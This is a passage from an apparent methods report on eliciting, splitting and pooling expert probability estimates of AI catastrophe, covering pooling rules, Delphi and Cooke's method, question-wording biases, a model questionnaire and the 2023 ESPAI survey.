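If 20 harm critics join the mixed panel and each answers 0.5 percent, the median drops from 2 to 0.9 percent and the mean from 7.7 to 6.5 percent. It would look as if experts had become less worried about AI, although the new members may want stricter rules on it than anyone else on the panel. If the question had been about serious damage to people's jobs or legal rights by 2030, their answers might have been the highest. A politician who cites the low median as a reason not to regulate AI companies would be using these critics' answers to support a policy they may oppose.

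Since the harm critique is compatible with any estimate, another 20 critics might answer 20 percent and end up next to the concerned members.

People who refuse to quantify the risk cause a different problem. Suppose 20 of them, rather than the critics, join the original 100. If they skip the question, the median stays at 2 percent, and readers will learn that a sixth of the experts considered it unanswerable only if the organizers publish the number of blanks. If the survey software requires a number and they all enter 1 percent, the median falls to 1 percent. If they enter 50 percent to signal that they have no idea, the median stays at 2 percent but the mean almost doubles, to 14.7 percent.

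Refusals also distort a combined estimate when they come mostly from one side. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, have given no probabilities. If all 30 members of the overstated-risk group also gave none, the median of the remaining 70 answers would still be 2 percent, but the mean would rise by more than a third, to 10.6 percent, even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

### What each pooling rule pays attention to

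In statistics, a pooling rule is a formula that combines many opinions into one. There are many such rules, and *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classifies and reviews those that existed at the time. Besides the median and the mean, forecasters often use the geometric mean of odds. Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so 10 percent is 1 to 9 and 1 percent is 1 to 99. The geometric mean of *n* people's odds is the *n*th root of their product. For these two answers, it is about 1 to 30, or 3.2 percent, while the ordinary mean of the probabilities is 5.5 percent.

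Here is how the three rules do on both panels when capable AI arrives and nobody changes *c*:

| Pooling rule | Both panels before | Mixed panel after | Trusting panel after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | 20% | 2.2% |
| Mean | 7.7% | 18.3% | 8.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.4% | 10.6% | 2.7% |

No pooling rule can distinguish the panels before the news, because pooling uses only the panels' answers, which are identical.

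The rules differ in whose opinion counts most. Very high answers pull up the mean far more than the median, and the geometric mean of odds is especially sensitive to tiny ones. If the 15 members of the biological-requirement group said one in a million instead of 0.3 percent, the geometric mean would fall from 2.4 to 0.7 percent, while the mean would barely change. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, or undefined if somebody else claimed certainty. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, therefore allow this kind of pooling only for people who rule nothing out. People who think machine intelligence is impossible are the most likely to answer zero, so an organizer who picks this rule has to decide how to handle their answers.

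Dietrich and List compare rules for combining probabilities by the principles they satisfy. When there are more than two possible outcomes, averaging, with or without extra weight for some experts, is the only rule that meets two conditions: the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, and if all members assign the same probabilities, the group does too. They think these conditions can justify averaging as a fair procedure, but not as the best use of the evidence.

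The mixed panel illustrates their objection. Suppose the organizers average the members' forecasts before capable AI arrives. The group then gives capable AI a 52.65 percent chance and catastrophe a 7.665 percent chance. When the AI arrives, the organizers update the group's estimate of catastrophe by dividing the second number by the first, which gives 14.6 percent. If each member instead updates individually and the organizers average afterward, the estimate is 18.3 percent. Only the order of the steps differs, so someone who controlled when the panel heard the news could influence the result.

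The lower figure still has some merit, because updating the pooled opinion automatically gives less weight to the people who thought capable AI unlikely and have just been badly wrong. Averaging afterward weights everyone equally.

Geometric pooling avoids the dependence on order. If the organizers apply it to the three possible outcomes (no capable AI, capable AI without catastrophe, and capable AI with catastrophe), they get 10.6 percent whether they pool before or after capable AI arrives. But Genest, in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, derives this property for groups whose members share a common likelihood for the data, meaning they agree on how strongly the news supports each possibility. AI experts often disagree about that. An AI that proves a famous theorem might look like a step toward AGI to someone with the slow-progress view, but it would mean much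 less to Jaeger, who had already conceded that algorithms are good at proofs.

Geometric pooling can also give different results depending on how the organizers divide up the possibilities. It gives the mixed panel a 4.7 percent chance of catastrophe when applied to the three outcomes before the arrival, but 2.4 percent when applied to a yes-or-no question. An organizer who wanted a particular headline could exploit this difference. Averaging gives 7.7 percent in both cases.

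It also matters whether the panelists have separate evidence. If several experts each arrive at 10 percent from private information, Dietrich and List argue that the group's probability should be lower than 10 percent, because all that information together is stronger than any part of it. They recommend multiplying probabilities in that case. But the low answers from the 75 doubters are not 75 separate confirmations of one finding. AI researchers read many of the same papers, and *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* notes that advice from highly correlated sources is unlikely to improve accuracy. The doubters also contradict each other. Forty-five of them give low answers because they think capable AI probably isn't coming this century, while the other 30 are nearly sure it is.

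### Whether to combine experts at all

Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argues that when expert opinions are hard to combine, analysts should take this as a warning and look for another kind of analysis instead of a better formula. He was writing about climate policy, where in his view analysts too often prepared tools for a benevolent world dictator who would weigh all the costs and benefits at once, which requires a single opinion. No such dictator exists, and the real audience is usually better served by a narrower analysis. AI policy has no single decision-maker either. A city council regulating its own agencies' software and a laboratory deciding whether to train a larger model may not need the same estimate.

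Morgan generally prefers to display the range of expert judgment. He says that if experts have very different underlying models of the science, a combined distribution may not adequately represent anyone's judgment. The mixed panel is an extreme case of this problem.

He also selects experts differently from a pollster, aiming to include every major perspective in a field rather than a statistically representative sample. The number of people in each group then depends largely on whom he invited, which affects any average of their answers. Medians can be especially sensitive to these choices. With 49 concerned members and 51 doubters in the same proportions as before, the mixed panel's median would be 2 percent, but with 51 concerned members and 49 doubters, it would be 27 percent.

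The main defense of combining forecasts is that it can improve accuracy substantially, as *Combining forecasts* (1989), Clemen's review of more than 200 items, concludes. The review also finds that simple methods often do reasonably well against complicated ones. When forecasters make different mistakes, some of the mistakes cancel. Combining also has a practical advantage. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, a medical statistics paper, points out that a larger model, such as one that estimates whether a treatment is worth its cost, often needs a single distribution as input. Running the whole analysis separately for each expert can become unmanageable.

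The same paper says that groups tend to perform better than the average individual. For the mean, this is partly a mathematical certainty. Forecasts are often scored by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If no catastrophe happens, the mixed panel's mean scores about 0.006 and its members average 0.018. If one does happen, the mean scores 0.853 and the members average 0.865. The mean scores better in both cases, as it would on any panel whose members disagree, so beating the average member is no evidence that 7.7 percent is close to the truth.

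Better evidence comes from questions with known answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe 49 studies in which 516 experts made 6,508 assessments of calibration variables, quantities whose true values analysts can check. Analysts can then give more weight to the experts who did well. Cooke and colleagues object that pooling without regard to track records assumes that differences in performance are random. For AI catastrophe, organizers could test experts on nearer questions, such as next year's benchmark results, but a good score on those might be more informative about an expert's *a* than about their *c*, because someone can be excellent at predicting what AI will be able to do without knowing whether people will keep control of it.

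The mean can also be defended without assuming that errors cancel. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a person who knows nothing about a subject, hears 1 percent from one expert and 10 percent from another, and doesn't know which to trust. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the listener's correct probability is the ordinary mean, 5.5 percent. By the same reasoning, 7.7 percent is a sensible belief for somebody who thinks exactly one of the mixed panel's four groups is right, with chances equal to their shares of the panel (15, 30, 30 and 25 percent). But that person has to think that a view's chance of being right is proportional to how many people who hold it were invited by the organizers.

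Much of the dispute depends on what the combined estimate is for. Cooke (2007) distinguishes three possible aims for a panel: a census of opinion, a political consensus and a rational consensus. For a census, a single number discards most of the information collected. A rational consensus requires a combined estimate, and performance on questions with known answers matters most for this aim. The big AI surveys are closest to a census, even if headlines present their medians as a verdict.

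Even when officials want a verdict, it may depend on the rule used to combine the estimates. If a law required emergency measures whenever the estimated risk exceeded 5 percent, the mixed panel's estimate would trigger them under the mean but not under the median or the geometric mean of odds.

Morgan's preference for showing the full range would prevent that, but it would not separate the mixed panel from the trusting one, because a chart of all 100 answers would look the same for both. The organizers would have to publish each person's *a* and *c* as well. Another approach, which Morgan credits to John Evans and others, is to have each expert judge how likely the rival models are to be correct. Evans's group did this for low-dose cancer risk from formaldehyde, using probability trees whose branches represented different accounts of the biology. An AI panelist could say how likely it is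 that intelligence needs living matter, and what the risk would be if it does and if it doesn't. This would distinguish a member of the biological-requirement group who gave that belief 99 percent from one who gave it 70.

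## Ways of splitting a risk question and the errors they introduce

The simplest way to tell Ingrid from Omar is to ask for *a* and *c* separately. Both put the total risk at 1 percent, but Ingrid would give capable AI a 2 percent chance of arriving and Omar would give it 80 percent. A third question, about the risk from weaker AI if capable AI never arrives, would complete the formula. But splitting a question can distort the answers, because people often judge the parts of an event inconsistently with the whole.

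Organizers can also route people by an earlier answer. People who put the probability of capable AI below, say, 10 percent would be asked what might prevent it, and everyone else would be asked about safeguards. Routing keeps a survey short, but organizers can't compare the two groups on questions that only one of them saw. It also sends people who answered 9 and 11 percent to different questions, even though their estimates are nearly the same.

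Asking experts for their reasons helps because a probability alone can be a poor guide to the attitude behind it. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives an example in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told a journalist that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction, then put the chance at about 15 percent. Written reasons take a lot of work to analyze, though. XPT participants wrote about a million words, and Karger warns that the published summary reflects his team's understanding of the debates.

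Discussion between rounds can also bring out reasons. In the XPT, participants first made forecasts alone and then debated online in teams. Teammates voted on the most useful comments, and the best ones won cash prizes. Over the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6 to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. The experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger isn't sure that persuasion caused even this change, because AI was in the news during those months. A better-run discussion might do more, because nobody steered the XPT debates toward the main points of disagreement. One participant, commenting on the institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, remembered often waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the question by then.

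### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

The American research organization RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get forecasts from experts without putting them in a room together. A facilitator sends everyone the same questions, and each expert answers alone and anonymously. The facilitator then reports the median and the range of the middle half of the answers. Experts may then revise their answers, and anyone who stays outside that range has to explain why. The facilitator circulates the explanations and repeats the process until the answers stop changing much.

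Anonymity keeps a famous professor from dominating, but the reported median still presses everyone toward it. On the mixed panel of 100, the middle 50 answers run from 0.9 to 2 percent. The facilitator would therefore ask for explanations from the biological-requirement group, at 0.3 percent, and the concerned members, at 27. The slow-progress and overstated-risk groups would never have to explain themselves, and nobody would learn that one gives capable AI 10 percent and the other 90. (A variant called the policy Delphi tries to set out disagreements instead of settling them.)

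The IDEA protocol puts less pressure on experts to agree, because they give private estimates both before and after a discussion. Each expert usually gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, which makes them consider evidence on both sides before committing. The facilitator tells them that the discussion is for sharing evidence and clarifying what the words mean, and that they needn't reach a consensus. Different schools of thought can stay visible if the organizers publish the individual estimates and reasons as well as the final average. But the organizers steer the discussion toward the largest differences between estimates, so two experts who both said 1 percent would attract no attention, even if their reasons differed.

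In Cooke's method, experts don't have to meet at all:

1. Each expert answers the real questions and a set of calibration questions, which the analysts can check. For every quantity, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile.
2. The analysts count where the true answers fall. With 20 calibration questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and 50th, nine between the 50th and 95th, and one above.
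3. They calculate how likely a mismatch as large as the expert's would be by chance if the expert were well calibrated. This is the calibration score. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges.
4. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff.
5. They take the weighted average of the experts' answers to the real questions.

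Experts don't have to conform, but the fourth step can exclude an entire school of thought. Suppose the calibration questions were about AI progress up to 2026, and the 45 members of the mixed panel who think capable AI is unlikely did badly enough to get zero weight. If the other 55 had equal weights, the panel's mean would rise from 7.7 to 12.8 percent. The analysts would also have discarded the 45 members' views on how dangerous capable AI would be, even though the calibration questions hadn't tested those views.

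Organizers could apply any of these methods to *a* and *c* instead of to the total. With Delphi, the slow-progress and overstated-risk groups would then at least see that they disagree about whether capable AI is coming.

### What a list of possibilities does to judgment

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978) tested how people judge the parts of a problem. Some participants saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with seven main branches that included the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". They had to imagine 100 cars that wouldn't start and say how many belonged under each branch. Other participants saw a diagram with three of the branches missing.

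College students who saw the full diagram put about 8 of the 100 cars under "all other problems". Removing three branches should have raised that figure to about 47, because the category then had to cover everything under them. Students who saw the shortened diagram put it at 14. Experienced mechanics did better but still added only about half of what they should have. A branch also seemed more important when the researchers presented it as two branches.

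*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later confirmed that people who know more about a subject make this mistake less often but still make it, so AI experts probably make it too. If a questionnaire listed engineered epidemics and loss of control as routes to catastrophe but left out war, respondents would probably assign too little probability to "other". The same could happen with a list of reasons for giving a low answer.

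In Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support. When a description spells out the ways an event could happen, its support stays the same or grows, because people think of evidence they would otherwise have missed. Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the causes of a randomly chosen death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58 percent. For others, the researchers split it into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and the averages added up to 73 percent.

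Suppose someone assigns a support of 2 to "AI catastrophe" and 98 to "no AI catastrophe", which gives a judged probability of 2 percent. If the question names three kinds of catastrophe and their supports add up to 4, the judgment rises to 4/102, or 3.9 percent. If the question instead lists the laws, safeguards and delays that might prevent a catastrophe, and the support for "no AI catastrophe" grows to 150, the judgment falls to 2/152, or 1.3 percent. Someone who wanted a higher or lower figure could get it by choosing which side to describe in detail.

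The theory also implies that the judged probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 100 percent, which would make a two-way split safe. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that such pairs can add up to more or less than 100 percent. Organizers could check for this by asking half the panel how likely a catastrophe is and the other half how likely it is that none happens.

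Splitting an event into successive steps carries a different risk. Finer steps can push the estimate down, because people may be reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Suppose a route to catastrophe has six steps, each 98 percent likely if the earlier ones have happened. The whole route is then 89 percent likely, but a cautious respondent who writes 90 percent for every step implies only 53 percent. Listing more routes can push the estimate up if respondents avoid very low probabilities. A respondent who won't go below 1 percent for any of ten independent routes implies a total of at least 9.6 percent.

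More detail about the routes can also lower the estimate. In several experiments, people who learned the probability of each path to an outcome judged the outcome less likely than people who didn't. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalyzed the original data and found that a small subset of people with extremely low answers substantially drove the result. They also tested whether these people had misunderstood the numbers. An organizer who shows experts many small probabilities should therefore check the individual answers before concluding that the whole panel sees less risk.

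These are reasons to split the question into very few parts. The formula for catastrophe needs only three numbers, and organizers can also ask experts for the overall probability directly and check whether it matches the formula's result.

### When the answer box changes the answer

The format of an answer can matter more than how the question is split. For its 2023 report on the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2 percent. Both figures were between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then surveyed the same people again, asking them to fill in the X in "1 in X". It also showed them about ten known probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn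 becoming a US president. The new medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which was 600,000 times lower than the first AI figure.

The format and the examples changed together, so the test can't show how much each contributed, but there is reason to suspect both. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that "5%" generally sounds less risky to people than "1 in 20". Someone who is mildly worried either way might therefore write a smaller probability in the second format, though it is very unlikely to be 600,000 times smaller. Karger told 80,000 Hours that when his team removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list, perhaps meaning only "very unlikely".

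Examples can also improve an estimate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and her first guess was below 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised it to 1 in 70,000. He put the true figure at about 1 in 50,000. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against a known figure, so it is unclear whether examples made the graduates' answers better or worse.

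The institute had not tried the test on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought the tournament participants were probably less affected, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much smaller effect would still be enormous. If the experts' figure fell by a factor of only 1,000, their 3 percent would become 3 in 100,000.

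If one skeptic answers 1 percent and another answers one in a million, the difference may therefore reflect the answer format more than their beliefs. Splitting the question helps somewhat, because the mixed panel's answers for *a* and *c* range from 1 to 90 percent, and people have far more practice with probabilities of that size than with one in a million.

### Asking about an event someone thinks impossible

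*c* is the probability that capable AI and catastrophe both occur, divided by the probability of capable AI. If someone gives capable AI a probability of zero, *c* is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. For someone who gives it 0.01 percent, *c* is defined, but they have probably never thought about it.

Even rare cases can be hard to imagine. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get probabilities from doctors who treat cancer of the esophagus, which is uncommon in the Netherlands. The doctors found it demanding or even impossible to picture 100 patients with certain characteristics. The researchers also tried questions about lotteries, but the doctors often found the situations hard to conceive because they were rare or unethical. Those patients were at least possible, whereas a person with the biological-requirement view thinks capable AI is impossible.

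The easiest remedy is to let such people skip the question. If all 15 members of the biological-requirement group skipped it, the mean *c* of the mixed panel would fall from 18.3 to 16.2 percent, because their *c* is 30 percent. The organizers would also not learn what they most need to know about the group, which is how its members would react if they turned out to be wrong.

Another remedy is to have skeptics predict what people who expect capable AI would say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, propose scoring forecasters partly on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. Karger also describes an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered questions that would soon be resolved. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for being correct, and both groups did better than people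 without either incentive. But predicting the other side's answers well shows only that a skeptic understands their view. A biologist could predict that worried colleagues will say 30 percent and still think they are all wrong.

It is better to describe capable AI by what it does. Jaeger, who thinks algorithms only mimic intelligence, might still be able to imagine a computer system that runs a year-long research project without help. The questionnaire can add that the system counts whether or not respondents would call it intelligent. Jaeger may still think no mimic could do this, so he should also be able to answer that he can't imagine it. The organizers can then report how many people chose that option instead of counting their answers as zero.

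### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

None of this helps much with the colleague who entered 1 percent just to reach the next page. For such cases, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that policymakers still ask for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

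Lohn uses the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility is your ignorance. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you've seen has a star.

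An expert's view of a catastrophe similarly has three parts that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N)

Lohn applies this to an earlier study in which a skeptical group put the risk at 0.1 percent and a concerned group at 25 percent. Nobody asked either group about their ignorance, so the figures for C, N and I below are invented, but they fit the probabilities exactly.

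| Group | C (belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

For the skeptics, the probability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 49.95), or 0.1 percent. For the concerned group, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15), or 25 percent. The two groups would agree about the evidence for a catastrophe, and their 250-fold disagreement would come entirely from how much evidence they think they have against one.

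The same figures separate disbelief from ignorance. Omar, who trusts the safeguards, might report C = 1, N = 99 and I = 0 percent, which makes both his probability and his plausibility 1 percent. The colleague who thinks nobody has any basis for a number would report I = 100 percent. The plausibility is then 100 percent, and the probability is undefined (zero divided by zero), which fairly represents having no estimate.

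However, the probabilities in such cases are sensitive to very small changes. If the concerned group's N were 0.05 percent instead of 0.15 percent, its probability would rise from 25 to 50 percent, and few people can tell amounts that small apart. Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that people have had less practice with them than with probabilities.

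Combining several experts' judgments is harder still. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's weight represents ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32 percent. If the rest is instead certainty that no catastrophe will happen, Dempster's rule, a common method, keeps only the combinations in which the experts agree. These have a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for no catastrophe, so the combined belief in catastrophe is 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4 percent. Yager's rule treats the contradictory combinations as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3 percent and a plausibility of 32 percent.

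Lohn's questions also can't distinguish between kinds of disbelief. Ingrid and Omar would both report strong evidence against a catastrophe, even though her evidence is about building capable AI and his is about controlling it.

### A model questionnaire

The questionnaire below asks for the total first, so that the later questions can't influence it. The organizers could give a random half of the panel questions 3 to 6 first to measure how much the order matters. Respondents write their reason before they see any list of reasons, and every list leaves room for an answer that isn't on it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticized LEAP on this last point, objecting that even the slowest of its three scenarios for AI assumed a lot of progress. The explanation of zero follows *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey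 that told respondents what several points on the percentage scale mean.

After question 6, the software should calculate the total from the answers to questions 3, 5 and 6. If a respondent gives 2 percent for capable AI by 2100, 50 percent for catastrophe if it exists and 1 percent if it doesn't, the total is almost 2 percent. If that person answered 1 percent to question 1, the software should show both figures and let the respondent change any answer. The organizers should keep both the original and revised answers.

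The introduction would read:

> A "catastrophe" is an event in which more than 10 percent of all people die within five years. "Capable AI" means computer systems that can do almost anything people do at a computer, including projects that take a team of experts a year, at least as well as the experts and without human help. These systems count whether or not you would call them intelligent. Please give probabilities as percentages, where zero means you are certain something will not happen. You may use decimals (0.1 percent is 1 chance in 1,000, and 0.0001 percent is 1 in a million). If you think nobody has grounds for a number, write "no number". If you can't imagine the situation well enough to answer, write "can't imagine".

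The questions would be:

1. How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100?
2. What is your main reason for that answer? Please write one or two sentences.
3. How likely is capable AI to exist by 2040? By 2100? At any time, however far in the future?
4. What is most likely to prevent or delay capable AI? Choose one: computers can't do these things, however long people work on them; the research will take a very long time; laws or agreements will stop it; a war or another disaster will stop it; nothing will delay it much; something else (please say what).
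5. Suppose capable AI exists by 2100, even if you don't expect it to. How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100?
6. Suppose capable AI does not exist by 2100. How likely is weaker AI to cause a catastrophe by then?
7. Please divide 100 points among three things: evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, evidence that it will not, and what nobody knows.
8. How much damage will AI do to people's jobs, rights or safety by 2030? Choose one: none, a little, a moderate amount, a great deal, don't know.
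9. Does public discussion of human extinction from AI make it easier or harder to deal with the harm AI is doing now? Choose one: easier, harder, no difference, don't know.

The table shows the answers that would identify each position. A respondent can match more than one row.

| Position | Identifying answers |
|---|---|
| Biological-requirement view | Near zero for all three dates in question 3, and "computers can't do these things" in question 4 |
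| Slow-progress view | Low for 2040 and 2100 but high for "at any time" in question 3, and "a very long time" in question 4 |
| Overstated-risk view | High for 2040 or 2100 in question 3, and low in question 5 |
| Harm critique | "A great deal" in question 8 and "harder" in question 9, with any answer to question 1 |
| Refusal to quantify | "No number" in questions 1 and 5, and most points on "what nobody knows" in question 7 |

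## Large surveys with fixed probability questions

ESPAI, Grace's survey series, includes rough versions of three questions in the model questionnaire: how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, when human-level AI will exist, and how badly things could go if human-level AI is built. Its newest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from 2024. The October 2023 round, which used almost the same questions and had 2,778 respondents, is the one that critics attacked and Grace has defended in detail.

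### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace's team had working email addresses for 18,459 of the authors it wrote to. It first tested two invitations on small groups, one offering $50 and the other offering nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone the money. In the end 15 percent of the people it reached took part, compared with the 4 percent that AI Impacts gives for a similar survey by O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), *What are AI researchers worried about?*

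The software randomly selected each person's questions and, often, which of several versions of a question they saw. The groups that saw different versions should therefore contain about the same mix of beliefs, so a large gap between two groups' answers has to come from the wording.

### Four ways to ask about disaster

Every respondent had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which can do every task better than human workers, "will at some point exist". They then divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

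Near the end of the survey, each person also answered one of three questions that don't assume HLMI. All three ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the first version the cause is "future AI advances". In the second it is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third repeats the first and adds "within the next 100 years". Grace and colleagues report these results:

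| Question | Assumes HLMI | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | Yes | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances | No | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | No | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances, next 100 years | No | 655 | 5% | 41% |

On the question that assumes HLMI, Ingrid would answer about 50 percent and Omar, who trusts the safeguards, about 1 percent. That question therefore separates the view that the risk is overstated from doubts about whether capable AI will arrive, but it can't separate Ingrid from a concerned colleague who also says 50 percent. The 100-year question separates Ingrid from that colleague but can't separate her from Omar.

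Everyone answered one question of each kind, so it seems comparing each person's two answers should identify all three. A big drop from the first answer to the second would mean doubt that HLMI is coming, and two low answers would mean trust in the safeguards.

Sorting individuals by subtracting one answer from the other would misclassify many of them, because risk estimates with and without the assumption of human-level AI aren't consistent enough. If human-level AI is more dangerous than weaker AI, the total risk can't be higher than the risk given human-level AI. But the mean answer was 9 percent with the assumption and 16.2 percent in the first version without it. One likely reason is that the HLMI question, which includes the assumption, asks respondents to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, while the extinction questions name only one. Some respondents may also have considered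 permanent disempowerment "bad" rather than "extremely bad".

The second version has a similar problem. Every catastrophe that results from losing control of AI also results from AI advances, so a catastrophe from losing control can't be more likely, but its median estimate was twice as high. Mentioning control may have brought a specific danger to mind, as support theory would predict. The difference is smaller than the medians suggest, though, because the share of respondents who answered 10 percent or higher was only four points larger. People tend to give round numbers, so when about half of them answer below 10 percent, a few people can move the median from 5 to 10. With groups of this size, a four-point gap could be chance, although the medians in 2022 were also 5 and 10.

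When respondents answer in round numbers, their answers can also shift without changing the median. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent. The median stayed at 5 percent, where it has been since 2016.

The 100-year version roughly indicates how many people hold the slow-progress view but still worry about the distant future. Adding the deadline reduced the share who answered 10 percent or more from 47 to 41 percent. If the respondents were consistent, about 6 percent think an eventual catastrophe is at least 10 percent likely but give a lower probability to one within a century. Most of the concerned respondents evidently didn't expect the danger to take more than a century.

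The biological-requirement view shows up only in the questions about dates. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. Some wrote "never" or "infinity", which the team entered as 100 million years. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Jaeger would write zero on that version, but so would somebody who expects HLMI in 2200. The published results don't include the number of people who wrote "never".

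People who refuse to quantify the risk are even harder to identify. Respondents could skip every question except the one about HLMI's long-run outcome, which the software required them to answer before continuing. Everyone who saw that question answered it, so anyone who thought such numbers were baseless either made some up or left the survey.

Harm critics could express part of their view. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserves over the next thirty years, and 86 percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes. But they point out that a scenario may worry people because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. They did not ask whether talk of extinction makes the other problems harder to solve.

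### Two dates for nearly the same event

The combined forecast in 2023 gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047. Other respondents forecast the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50 percent date was 69 years later, in 2116. This is strange, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, since both questions are only about feasibility.

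Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap, but they mention two differences. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before giving a date for all occupations, people in the labor group gave dates for four specific ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named an existing job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date. The gap has been more than 60 years in every round from 2016 to 2023, so it isn't due to chance.

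The form of the answer also affects the forecast. The combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance of HLMI after 17 years when respondents had to name the number of years, and after 34 years when they had to give probabilities for fixed years.

Someone could easily mistake these gaps for a disagreement between schools. If one team asked computer scientists about tasks and another asked economists about jobs, the second team might conclude that economists hold the slow-progress view, even if the two groups think alike. Real differences between groups can be much smaller than the effect of wording. ESPAI respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, which is less than a sixth of the gap between tasks and jobs. Even the 17-year gap between the two answer forms is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023.

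However, differences in wording can't explain disagreement among people who answered the same version, and their answers to the first extinction question varied widely. Comparing skeptics with other experts is therefore reasonable as long as everyone answered the same version.

The team's method of combining dates can also make two kinds of skeptic look like one. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers to show how the probability rises over time, then averaged the curves. Someone who answers "never" contributes a probability of about zero to every year's average. If 20 percent of respondents gave this answer, the other 80 percent would have to average 62.5 percent before the combined forecast reached 50 percent. A late combined date can mean that most people expect slow progress, or that a minority expects none and the rest expect fairly fast progress.

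The dates would be more useful if matched with the same people's answers about HLMI's long-run outcome. A late date and a bad outcome would suggest Ingrid's view, and an early date and a good outcome would suggest Omar's. The paper reports the dates and outcomes separately, but the anonymized answers are public, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Weinstein-Raun, 2024) introduces open-source code by Tom Adamczewski for analyzing them. The analyst would have to separate the answers by question wording, which would leave smaller groups.

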